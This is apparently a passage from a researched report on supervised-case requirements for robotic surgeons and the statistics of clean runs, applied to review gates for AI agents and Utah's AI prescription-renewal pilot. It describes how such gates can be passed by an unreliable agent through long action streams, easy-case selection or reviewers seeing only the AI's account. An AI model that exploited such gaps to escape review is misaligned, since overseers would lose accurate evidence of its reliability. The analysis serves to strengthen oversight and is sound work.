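American hospitals' requirements vary much less than the learning curves do. A review published in 2021 compared 42 hospital policies from around the country and found an average requirement of 3.24 proctored cases (standard deviation 1.69, range 1 to 10). Harrison's two cases would have been below average but unremarkable. By this later comparison, the Intuitive representative who told the hospital in Billings that five was "on the high side" was right relative to other hospitals' requirements.

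Most policies treated the number of proctored cases as a stand-in for skill. Thirty-four of the 42 policies set conditions for keeping robotic privileges, usually a minimum number of operations, which averaged about seven a year. Only 11 limited how long a surgeon could go between robotic cases. Policies rarely described ongoing measurement of surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. The reviewers, two of whom had disclosed ties to Intuitive, concluded that the policies were probably inadequate to ensure surgeons were proficient. The sample of 42 hospitals is small, but the pattern is consistent with the trouble many hospitals have with ongoing review of their staff in general.

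Surgical societies also disagree about the number. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a society of robotic urologists advises three to five proctored cases. *Robotic surgery governance structures* reports that the Royal College of Surgeons of England set a minimum of ten in 2023, or five for surgeons who learned robotics in a fellowship. Under the College's rules, surgeons must first spend at least nine hours on a simulator and score above 90% on every measure. The same proctor should supervise all of a surgeon's cases. The proctor must have done more than 100 operations with that type of robot and be able to take over if necessary.

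In 2024, by contrast, the Association of Upper Gastrointestinal Surgery of Great Britain and Ireland set no minimum or maximum number of proctored operations. It said proctoring should continue until the surgeon and the proctor agree that the surgeon is safe to operate alone. The proctor can therefore hold back a surgeon who has done ten cases badly, but has no required number to cite when a confident colleague, or a hospital with a full operating schedule, wants to stop at two.

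In gynecology, Rusch, Ind and colleagues surveyed a panel of 12, nearly all experienced robotic surgeons, for their *Recommendations for a standardised educational program in robot assisted gynaecological surgery* (2019). Eighty percent agreed on a minimum of ten proctored cases, just enough to count as consensus. Only 60% agreed that surgeons should keep reporting their results after certification, so the panel did not reach consensus on collecting the data that would show whether ten was the right minimum.

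*Correction* (2025), by Harris, Bannon and Collins, gives corrected results from a consensus study in which 92% of the British surgical trainees who took part favored credentialing in robotic surgery. Eighty-seven percent wanted it to require a minimum number of operations performed, and 91% wanted the final sign-off to include video assessment. The trainees would have to pass that assessment themselves, but they would also benefit from a certificate that every hospital accepted.

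### Testing skill instead of counting cases

*Development and validation of objective performance metrics for robot-assisted basic surgical skills*, published in October 2026, gives an example of a proficiency gate. Trainees use a robot to sew chicken tissue together, as a surgeon would join the bladder to the urethra after removing a prostate. To pass, they must make fewer than ten errors, none of them critical. An error is critical if, in a real operation, it would cause irreversible harm or directly endanger the patient. The researchers based the error limit on the performance of surgeons who had made no critical errors, including nine experts.

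The largest trial of this approach in this report tested the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery, a basic-skills curriculum that isn't tied to one manufacturer's robot. Thirty-three experienced robotic surgeons performed its seven tasks to set the standard. The researchers then randomly assigned 123 inexperienced trainees at 12 teaching centers to four groups. Three groups practiced until they met the experts' standard, one on a physical dome-shaped model and the other two each on a different simulator. Trainees in the fourth group followed their center's existing robotics curriculum.

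In *Proving the Effectiveness of the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS) Skills Curriculum* (Moglia, 2020), all four groups improved. On a final test of skill transfer to a new task, two of the three groups trained to the standard were faster than the control group, but only the group that used the dome also made fewer errors. This is a modest advantage over ordinary training, and none of the training or testing involved patients.

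The trial also found that raters who watched the same performance agreed closely when they used a checklist, with reliability of 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less, at 0.40 to 0.67, when they gave overall ratings of qualities such as efficiency and control of the robot. Many proctors use forms that ask for overall ratings, so at a hospital with a minimum score, such as Stony Brook, whether a surgeon passes may depend partly on who the proctor is.

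Puliatti, Rodriguez Peñaranda and colleagues report more striking results from another randomized trial in *Randomised trial on the economic impact of proficiency‐based progression* (2026). They assigned 48 Belgian medical students to four groups, and 47 finished. Each student had up to three and a half days to reach a set standard at sewing chicken tissue with a da Vinci robot. Three groups learned from trainers who scored them against a list of defined errors. The fourth learned from experienced surgeons who were known as good teachers but didn't use the list.

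Every student in the first three groups reached the standard, but only 58% of the conventional group, taught by the experienced surgeons, did. Students who also had to pass a theory test before touching the robot needed about six attempts on average, compared with 15 in the conventional group. The comparison is not quite fair, because the conventional group was tested on a list of errors that only the other groups had learned to avoid, so some of the difference may come from knowing what the examiner counts. Still, if the listed errors harm patients, teaching people to avoid them is a good idea.

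The trial also shows why few hospitals would build such a test themselves. Developing the scoring system and online lessons cost about €132,000. With 12 trainees, the full program cost about €14,100 each, twice as much as conventional teaching, and it became the cheaper option only above about 25 trainees. A hospital that trains two or three robotic surgeons a year would do better to use a professional society's test. One may soon be available, because the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons acquired the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery in 2025. The society wants it to work like its existing programs for keyhole surgery and endoscopy, according to *Training benchmarks for the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery virtual reality tasks*, published in June 2026.

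### A European program that tested surgeons on patients

Skill in operating on a chicken is still very different from skill in an operating room. The European Academy of Robotic Colorectal Surgery came closer to testing operating-room skill, with a program for specialists already in practice. Panteleimonitis, Miskovic and colleagues examined the program's results in *Short-term clinical outcomes of a European training programme for robotic colorectal surgery* (2020).

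After simulator practice and online lessons, each surgeon operated under a proctor, first at the proctor's hospital and then at the surgeon's own. Both filled in a rating form after every case, and the proctor used the scores to decide how many more cases the surgeon needed. The surgeon then submitted unedited videos of two complete operations. Assessors scored the videos without knowing who had operated, which made it harder to pass a colleague out of friendship. Proctors also had to qualify, by completing at least 200 robotic bowel resections and a video assessment.

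The study covers 1,130 operations at 26 European centers between 2014 and 2018. Surgeons in training performed 323 of them under supervision, graduates of the program performed 626 and proctors performed 181. Training cases took a median of 302 minutes, compared with 265 for graduates and 255 for proctors, and patients in training cases stayed in the hospital a day longer. Serious complications followed 10.2% of training cases, 8.5% of graduates' cases and 9.4% of proctors' cases, differences that could be due to chance. Surgeons in training had to switch to open surgery in 2.2% of cases, slightly less often than the other two groups.

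These are good results, but nobody made the comparison that matters most here, between the graduates and surgeons who had started operating alone after a fixed two or three cases. A proctor was present for every training case, so the low complication rate shows that supervised beginners can be safe but is weak evidence of how they would have done alone. The graduates' results are better evidence for the gate. But hospitals reported their own figures, and surgeons in training may have had easier patients, since the program encouraged them to start with simpler cancers.

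The program's proctors, who used scores to decide when to end supervision, oversaw an average of at least nine training cases per surgeon (323 cases among at most 35 surgeons), nearly three times the average in the American policies. Bowel surgery may be harder to learn than some other robotic operations, and this program aimed to teach both colon and rectal procedures. Even so, a hospital that ends supervision after three cases without checking scores is probably stopping earlier than most of these proctors would have.

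### Do these requirements make patients safer?

Hospitals require supervised cases because they assume patients will do better as a result. Tou, Au and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2023 for the *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery (2024)* and found no data linking credentialing to surgeons' performance or patients' results. They wrote only that credentialing "could be considered", and rated the evidence as very low quality. They also declined to say whether training surgeons to a measured standard gives better results than other supervised training.

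The guideline does say that an experienced surgeon should be present for a surgeon's first robotic colorectal cases, but it bases this on expert opinion alone. Tou and colleagues asked whether it would be ethical to compare surgeons who had such help with surgeons who did not. It probably wouldn't be, because few patients would agree to be a surgeon's first robotic case without an experienced surgeon present, and few ethics committees would let researchers ask them.

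Later work has come closer to answering the question but hasn't settled it. In October 2025, the designers of a training program for robotic hernia repair answered a critic in *Reply to “Ensuring clinical translation of the Hernia ASCEND Hugo™ RAS training pathway”*. They agreed that patient outcomes must be the final test of any program and conceded that few studies link robotic curricula to operative results. But they argued that trials in other areas of surgery had already shown that training to a measured standard reduces errors, so nobody needed to prove the principle again. That is a reasonable argument for using such training, but it doesn't show how much patients benefit or what score is high enough.

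*Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*, a Japanese study from September 2026, reported that data a robot records about the surgeon's hand movements can predict how patients fare. The study covered only 98 operations, but if larger studies confirm the result, hospitals could measure skill directly instead of relying on a proctor's impressions. *ROBECS one*, a Swiss pilot published in November 2026, tested whether a curriculum built around performance standards was feasible. Neither study compared patients at hospitals with stricter rules to patients at hospitals with looser ones.

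There is also indirect evidence that early supervision should help. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports that most serious complications occur during the learning period, and that injuries to blood vessels during prostatectomy are concentrated in a surgeon's first 50 cases. Tou and colleagues cite several studies in which more skillful surgeons had better results. Watching beginners and holding back the weak ones therefore probably helps patients, but it is unclear how many operations should be supervised. Injuries spread over 50 cases are a reason to supervise more than three, but they don't show that supervising ten instead of three would prevent many of them.

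American hospitals already require anything from one to ten cases, so researchers could fairly compare surgeons' first solo operations under different rules without withholding help from anyone. They would have to account for each surgeon's experience and for differences between hospitals, because one that requires ten cases is probably more careful in other ways too. Tou and colleagues propose a registry, independent of the robots' manufacturers, that would record surgeons' earlier experience and training alongside their patients' results.

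### The case for requiring only a few cases

The best argument for a low count is that most new robotic surgeons are already experienced surgeons. They know the anatomy and can usually switch to open or keyhole surgery if they have trouble with the robot. A surgeon who has done hundreds of robotic prostatectomies may need almost no supervision with the machine when starting on kidneys, as the Japanese surgeon who needed only four cases suggests. The Dutch results also support low requirements, since those surgeons' patients did well even while the surgeons were slow.

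This argument is weaker for someone like Bildsten, who knew the open operation well but was new to the robot. But Hashimoto's surgeon had done 500 open prostatectomies and still needed 50 robotic cases to reduce complications to an acceptable level. Open surgery also gives no practice in deciding which patients suit the robot.

Proctors are also scarce. Eight of the ten whom Harji and colleagues interviewed supervised no more than about 30 operations a year, on top of treating their own patients. Thirty operations would be enough for ten new surgeons if each needed three supervised cases, but for only three surgeons if each needed ten. The interviewed proctors said that manufacturers were already loosening their criteria for proctors to meet demand. A hospital that requires ten cases may therefore get a less experienced proctor, or several who each see too few operations to judge the surgeon's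 progress.

The third reason is that skills fade without use. The Royal College of Surgeons of England wants surgeons who have not operated robotically for more than 90 days to pass simulator exercises again, unless they do many cases a year. If a new surgeon has to wait a month for each visit from a proctor, ten supervised cases will take most of a year, and between visits she may forget some of what she learned. She would probably learn more from five cases in five weeks. Requiring a minimum pace would deal with this better than requiring fewer cases, but only 11 of the 42 American policies limited the time between cases.

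These arguments support a low number only for some surgeons. Stony Brook and the Royal College both require less supervision for surgeons who have already trained on the robot, which is a sensible way to use scarce proctors. The hardest case is a hospital that has just bought its first robot. Its surgeons have the least experience and probably need the most supervision, but it has no proctors of its own.

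## What does a run of supervised successes prove?

A short run proves very little by itself. A surgeon who fails in half of all operations still has a one-in-four chance of completing two without a failure, and a one-in-eight chance of completing three. A hospital that accepts two or three proctored cases is therefore relying mostly on what it already knows about the surgeon. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent when a person has reviewed its first few actions.

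### What a clean run can rule out

Suppose that a surgeon or an agent fails in a fraction p of cases, and that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n, so a long clean run is unlikely if p is high. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would give the run less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate not ruled out, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is called the 95% upper limit.

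| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |

Harrison required two cases, the average American policy required about three, and Stony Brook required at least five. A Utah rule on AI prescribing uses 250.

Beyond about 30 cases, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule at a time when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. The same calculation gives the number of clean cases needed to meet a given standard. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean cases, a figure that Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to safety tests of AI models.

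In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate that ten clean approvals of an AI agent's actions can't rule out a failure rate of up to 25.9%, and they warn that this limit is not the chance that the next action fails. Likewise, two clean cases can't rule out a 78% failure rate for a surgeon, but that doesn't mean the surgeon probably fails that often.

### What earlier experience adds

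An experienced surgeon is very unlikely to fail in three operations out of four, and Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the first supervised case, and updates it after every result. A convenient prior for a failure rate is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). Each failure adds one to a, and each success adds one to b.

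If a hospital expects a surgeon to fail about 2% of the time, its belief about her failure rate can be described as Beta(1, 49). After two successes, it becomes Beta(1, 51), and the expected failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.9%. If reviewers know nothing about an AI agent and consider every failure rate equally plausible, their belief is Beta(1, 1), with an average of 50%. After two successes, it becomes Beta(1, 3), and the expected rate falls to 25%. The reviewers learn a lot about the agent and almost nothing about the surgeon from two successes, but the surgeon is still by far the safer choice.

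A low count can therefore be reasonable, but only if the prior is reasonable too. Starting from Beta(1, 1), it takes 48 clean cases to reach Beta(1, 49). Using Beta(1, 49) as a surgeon's prior therefore amounts to claiming that her earlier work is worth 48 clean robotic operations. That may be fair for a surgeon who has done hundreds of robotic prostatectomies and is moving on to kidneys. It would have been generous to Bildsten, whose earlier prostatectomies were all open.

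*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for putting all available information into the prior, because it is "better to be candid than conservative." Supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting recommendations, and deliberately cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions later. This is good advice for a hospital with no commercial interest in the result, but a prior is a judgment, and anyone who wants fewer supervised cases can get them by choosing an optimistic one.

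A strong prior also makes the gate nearly pointless as a test. If the surgeon in the example had failed in one of her two cases, her expected failure rate would have risen only to 3.8%, and a hospital that believed its prior would probably still let her operate alone.

### Deciding as the cases come in

The limits in the table hold only if someone sets the number of cases in advance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, notes that such bounds "do not support optional stopping." A supervisor who keeps watching until the latest run looks good enough will eventually see one that does, even from a poor trainee.

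Taneja and Weber's own rule has this problem. Their company makes software that approves or blocks agents' actions, and the rule frees an agent from review after an unbroken run of approvals. A rejection resets the count to zero. Ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 59 clean actions in a row, and they calculate that an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time needs 392 actions on average to achieve that run. By the same formula, an agent that fails 10% of the time needs about 5,000. A busy agent could take that many actions within weeks, so the rule delays an unreliable agent's release from review but doesn't prevent it.

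A sequential test avoids this by scoring every case. The hospital chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 1%, and an unacceptable one, say 5%, and accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. A surgeon with the unacceptable rate is about 0.96 times as likely to succeed in a given case as one with the acceptable rate (0.95 divided by 0.99), and five times as likely to fail. The score therefore starts at 1, and the hospital multiplies it by 0.96 after each success and by 5 after each failure. The surgeon passes the test if the score falls to 1/19 (0.05 divided by 0.95) and fails the test if it reaches 19.

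A surgeon with no failures passes after 72 cases. One failure multiplies the score by five and raises the total needed to 112 cases. Two failures in the first eight cases end the test.

A simple rule requiring 59 cases without a failure would also keep out most surgeons who fail 5% of the time, and it is shorter than the sequential test. But 45% of surgeons who fail only 1% of the time would have at least one failure in those 59 cases and be turned away. The sequential test is longer mainly because it lets a good surgeon make up for an unlucky failure with more successes.

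Looser standards need far fewer cases. *Achieving Lumbar Epidural Block Competency in Inexperienced Trainees* treats a 10% failure rate as acceptable and 30% as unacceptable, with a 10% chance of error each way. By its formulas, nine attempts in a row without a failure are enough. A single-digit count can thus separate decent trainees from poor ones when failures are common, such as an epidural that the tutor has to finish, but it is nearly useless for failures as rare as a torn rectum.

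Hospitals use a related tool, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM chart, to follow surgeons over time. The chart plots a running total that rises by a large step after each failure and falls by a small one after each success. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the version used to detect a decline in performance. Its total can never go below zero, so years of good results can't offset a bad month. When the total crosses a set limit, the hospital investigates.

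This version suits established surgeons better than beginners, who fail often enough to set off constant alarms. The learning-curve CUSUM starts from the opposite assumption, that the trainee is not yet proficient until the chart shows otherwise. In *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning*, researchers used it on two trainees who were learning to choose the size of artificial hip sockets. They simulated 10,000 series of 120 procedures to set the limit, so that the chart would show proficiency about 94% of the time for a trainee with an acceptable 15% failure rate. A hospital could use a chart like this as a proficiency gate.

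Many published learning curves use a third kind of chart, which tracks how far each operating time is above or below the surgeon's own average. Researchers often take the peak as the point of proficiency. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CUSUM learning curves*, tested this on console times from 1,094 surgeons who had each done at least 100 robotic prostatectomies. When they charted the first 50 cases, the peak came between cases 17 and 24, depending on how quickly the surgeons had done their first 20. When they charted the same surgeons' first 100 cases, the peak came between cases 35 and 49.

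The peak marks where operating time drops to its average, and adding later, faster operations lowers that average, so the peak comes later. This is probably one reason short studies give such low estimates of the learning curve. Lin and colleagues all worked for Intuitive, so they deserve credit for publishing a result that undermines low estimates. Charting complications instead of operating time can also raise the estimate a lot. Surgeons writing for MDedge used complications to put the threshold for robotic hysterectomy at about 91 cases, whereas earlier studies based on operating time put it at 20 to 50.

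### When the supervisor prevents the failures

Even a perfect statistical test can use only the recorded outcomes, and a proctor's job is to stop errors before they affect those outcomes. Suppose that a trainee makes a serious error in 10% of operations and the proctor catches 90% of the errors in time, so that patients are harmed in 1% of operations. If the hospital counts only harm, the trainee has a 49% chance of completing 72 clean cases in a row, the same as an unsupervised surgeon who makes a serious error in 1% of operations. When the trainee operates without the proctor, the rate of harm rises from 1% to 10%.

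*Surgical Results of Phacoemulsification Performed by Residents* (Lee, Hou and Lin, 2022) shows how large this effect can be. It covers 1,409 cataract operations that 63 trainees performed under one supervisor in Taiwan. The supervisor took over after three failed attempts at any maneuver, among other reasons. He stepped in 402 times, and trainees had to stop in another 155 operations because of major complications.

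Fourth-year trainees had complications in 12% of their operations and first-years in 13%. But fourth-years finished 76% of their operations themselves, and first-years finished 13%. A hospital that looked only at complications could have concluded that first-years were about as ready to operate alone as fourth-years. The first-year figures are rough because they come from only 15 operations, but second-years, with 113 operations, also finished far fewer than fourth-years did (31%), and had complications in 20%.

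The obvious remedy is to count a rescue as a failure. The epidural study did this by defining success as finishing without the tutor's help. The equivalent for an AI agent is the correction rate, the share of its reviewed outputs that a human had to change or reject. These counts will somewhat overstate failures, because a supervisor may also step in to save time or because they are nervous. Overstating failures is safer than understating them when the counts are used to decide when to remove the supervisor.

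Taneja and Weber worry that a clean run under review may reflect the reviewer rather than the agent, and they know of no way to fix this from the approval record alone. This seems too pessimistic about their own rule. A rejection ends the run, so any error the reviewer rejects already counts against the agent. The remaining gaps are errors that an inattentive reviewer approves and small problems that a helpful reviewer fixes without recording a rejection.

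A surgical log may also not show how much of the operation the trainee did. In *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, Guo, Elharake and colleagues (2026) measured the trainee's share using data from the da Vinci robot. In 42 lung operations, senior trainees at a second console accounted for 15% of the instruments' movement and 23% of their time in use. The trainees' share was smallest in freeing the pulmonary artery, one of the riskiest steps.

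The trainees in this study were residents and fellows, who expect to share an operation with their teacher, while a surgeon with a proctor would normally do much more of it. Still, the study, which Intuitive employees co-wrote, suggests a simple safeguard. A hospital could check the robot's records to see who performed the dangerous steps before it counts a case toward the total.

### Easy cases and repeated cases

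Supervised cases are often easier than later ones because nobody wants a beginner to start with the hardest patients. Suppose a surgeon fails in 1% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones. If all her supervised cases are easy, her record will point to a failure rate of 1%, no matter how many she does. If a third of her later cases are hard, her failure rate in those later cases will be 4%. Taylor was a hard first solo case, and Harrison would have learned little about how Bildsten would manage it from a record of thin patients with no earlier surgery.

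The way cases are assigned can also hide trainees' progress. Lee and colleagues think complications didn't fall clearly with seniority partly because teachers gave better trainees harder cases.

Risk adjustment solves part of this problem by giving a failure less weight when the patient was likely to do badly anyway. In *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner found in simulations that a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performed much better than another display that hospitals commonly use to track surgeons case by case. But no adjustment can show how a surgeon handles a kind of patient she has never treated, so the hospital has to include some hard cases while the proctor is still there, or limit her solo work to the kinds of cases she has already done.

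Some evidence suggests that including difficult cases can be safe. *MyIntuitive telemetry identifies proficiency thresholds in robotic pancreaticoduodenectomy* describes a center that took on difficult pancreas operations from the start. It excluded only patients with extreme obesity, an expected need for blood vessel reconstruction, or after-effects of severe pancreatitis. Two percent of patients died within 90 days, which the surgeons considered acceptable. The surgeons switched to open surgery less often as they gained experience. However, they were ready to switch early, and one center's results don't show that others would do as well.

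A less obvious problem is that the zero-failure formula counts every case as independent evidence. Five operations on similar patients with the same proctor and team are not five independent tests. An AI agent's tasks can be much more repetitive. An agent that handles one simple refund correctly will probably handle the next nine like it correctly too, and the ten together show little about how it would handle a complicated one.

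In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured this by running agents up to 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of problems that require reasoning and tools. They report an intraclass correlation, which is near 0 if repeated attempts at one question are no more alike than attempts at different questions, and 1 if an agent always gets the same result on the same question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions.

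Suppose a reviewer watches an agent do ten tasks ten times each, for 100 actions in total. With correlations in that range, the standard correction treats these as only about 13 to 27 independent cases. If none of the 100 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is then roughly 11% to 21%, rather than the 3% in the table.

Having an AI model review the same work several times doesn't help much either. On one test set, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

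### Disasters too rare to appear

A disaster that happens once in 1,000 cases has a 0.5% chance of appearing in five supervised cases and a 22% chance of appearing in 250. Ruling out a rate that high would take almost 3,000 cases without a disaster. Kaur makes a similar point about AI safety tests. A test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers can hardly distinguish a model that gives one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts from a model that gives half as many, because the first is still 77% as likely as the second to produce that result.

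One way around this is to measure how close each case came to going wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each query would draw a harmful answer from a language model, even when the model's actual answer was harmless. They then projected how high the worst of these probabilities would be across many more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A proctor who writes down near misses collects the same sort of evidence, though from far fewer cases.

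A forecast made this way tends to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that was missing from the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried the same forecast on toxic prompts from real conversations, and it was too low for all eleven language models.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses kinds of failure that testing has missed. It draws on a method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a species not seen before. If many of the kinds of failure found so far have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. The paper's procedure puts an upper limit on the chance that the next case brings a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid even if the tester checks it after every case and stops when it looks low enough.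 The paper also extends the procedure to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use. The limit doesn't measure how bad the unseen failures would be, however, and a hospital or a company might reasonably accept a 1% chance of a new kind of minor error but not of a new kind of fatal one.

### From 250 cases to 10,000

How much a failure rate matters depends on how much work follows. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the simplest estimate, the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. After 250 clean cases, a failure rate of 1.2% is still possible. At that rate, a surgeon who does 200 operations a year would have two or three failures in that time, while an AI agent would have 120 in 10,000 actions, which it might take in a day.

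For some dangers the number of attempts matters even more, because an agent can build on its partial successes. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten test attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, that record supports putting its chance of completing the task below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports this for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test.

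Supervision alone can't provide much assurance at this scale. To be 95% confident that an agent would average no more than one failure in 10,000 unsupervised actions, a company would first have to review about 30,000 actions and find no failures.

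## Where must an AI system already complete supervised cases before acting alone?

The clearest example is in Utah, where physicians must check an AI system's early prescriptions before it may send any to a pharmacy on its own. Doctronic, a New York startup, began renewing prescriptions under this rule around the start of 2026. About seven months later, physicians were still checking every renewal. California has a comparable system for driverless cars, with a separate permit for each stage.

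### The rule for Doctronic

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily relax such a rule for one company if the agency in charge of the rule agrees. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft" in its title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

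Doctronic's system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. She then answers questions about why she takes the drug, whether it is working, any side effects, her other medications and changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal. If they don't, or if something looks risky, it refers her to a physician. About 190 drugs were eligible at first, none of them controlled substances.

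The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians still review every decision, but only after the prescription has gone out. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and each quarter they analyze the cases the system referred to physicians.

That last phase offers little protection against rare errors. If 10,000 renewals included ten serious mistakes, a random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time.

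Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample and the third as random sampling, but the signed text has physicians review every decision in the second phase.

Accounts of the first threshold differ too, partly because the state changed it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. In January 2026, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* already reported the threshold as 250 per drug class, so Doctronic may have been using the stricter rule before the state adopted it.

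The original agreement, however, counted patients rather than prescriptions. One patient can supply several prescriptions, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients came back almost immediately for a second or third. A patient's second renewal is probably a weaker test of the system than a new patient's first, because much of the returning patient's medical history is the same.

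Counting by group makes up for this many times over. If the groups are the agreement's drug classes, which number at least nine, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before no group needs advance review. But a group can still contain easy and hard cases. The agreement lists aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a prescription blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. Most of the 250 prescriptions reviewed for that class could be for aspirin, much as a new surgeon could complete her proctored cases on thin patients.

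The original agreement also sets no minimum rate at which physicians must agree with the AI, though it lists that rate as something to measure. Under those terms, Doctronic's advancement depends on completing a set number of cases and on the office's judgment. The office's own description of its pilots is stricter: a tool ordinarily "has to meet a numeric agreement rate" with the clinicians checking it, and can't advance if it misses a benchmark.

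Legion Health, which has a similar agreement to renew psychiatric prescriptions, does have to meet a numerical standard. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first 250, so Legion can't advance just by processing enough requests.

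The difference may be partly because Doctronic came first. Its supervision plan comes from the company's own proposal, which the state attached to the agreement. The office says that a company can only propose benchmarks and that the state has to approve them. Before launch, the office also sent Doctronic's proposal to several medical professionals and adopted many of their changes, but nobody seems to have insisted on a passing score.

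### What the first results measured

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as lab results.

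A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. Physicians thought that 31% of the AI's referrals were overly cautious. So out of every 100 requests, the first physician questioned six or seven renewals, both physicians questioned about two, and the AI referred about nine patients to a physician unnecessarily.

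The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because this kind of second review can only raise the rate of agreement. Physicians reviewed again the renewals that a colleague had questioned, but the published figures don't include second opinions on the renewals that a colleague had approved. A second physician might have disagreed with some of those approvals.

In slides titled *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah told the Medical Licensing Board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That would be a good result, since no system can match every physician if physicians disagree. But a fair comparison needs two physicians to review the same random sample of requests without seeing each other's answers or the AI's. The second reviews in the published results covered only disputed cases, and it is unclear whether the state had any other data on how often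 reviewers agreed.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the true rate of first-time agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%, still below the 98% that Legion has to reach. With fewer requests, the range would be wider.

A more serious limitation is that physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If a patient had developed a stomach ulcer and the AI failed to find out, the reviewer would see a routine request and approve it, and the case would count as the physician agreeing with the AI. A proctor in an operating room can see the patient, but Doctronic's reviewers mostly see the AI's account. When they agree with the AI, that is better evidence that it reasons well than that it takes a good history. The agreement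 also requires physicians to evaluate the accuracy of the history taking, but they can hardly do that without another source to check it against.

The rate of agreement also depends on which cases the AI keeps. A system that refers every difficult request to a physician and approves only the easy ones will have a high agreement rate on its approvals. Doctronic's AI referred more than a quarter of requests, so the 91% covers only those it considered safe to renew. The state called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

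If Doctronic does that, the AI will start approving requests that it used to refer, which are probably harder than those on its record. Restarting the count for these kinds of request would be sensible, but the original agreement doesn't require it.

Doctronic had a much higher figure before the pilot, from a study cited in its proposal. In 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. A spokeswoman for Utah's Department of Commerce was apparently referring to this study when she told Axios that the AI's "prescription recommendations" matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases. Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote the study.

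The study compared how the AI and the clinician would treat urgent-care patients with new complaints, whereas in the pilot a physician has to decide whether patients can safely continue a drug they have taken for months or years. The urgent-care measure also seems to have been easy to satisfy. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same 500 cases, so in many of them the two disagreed about what was wrong but still chose compatible treatments. This can happen when the treatment for several minor illnesses is rest and a painkiller.

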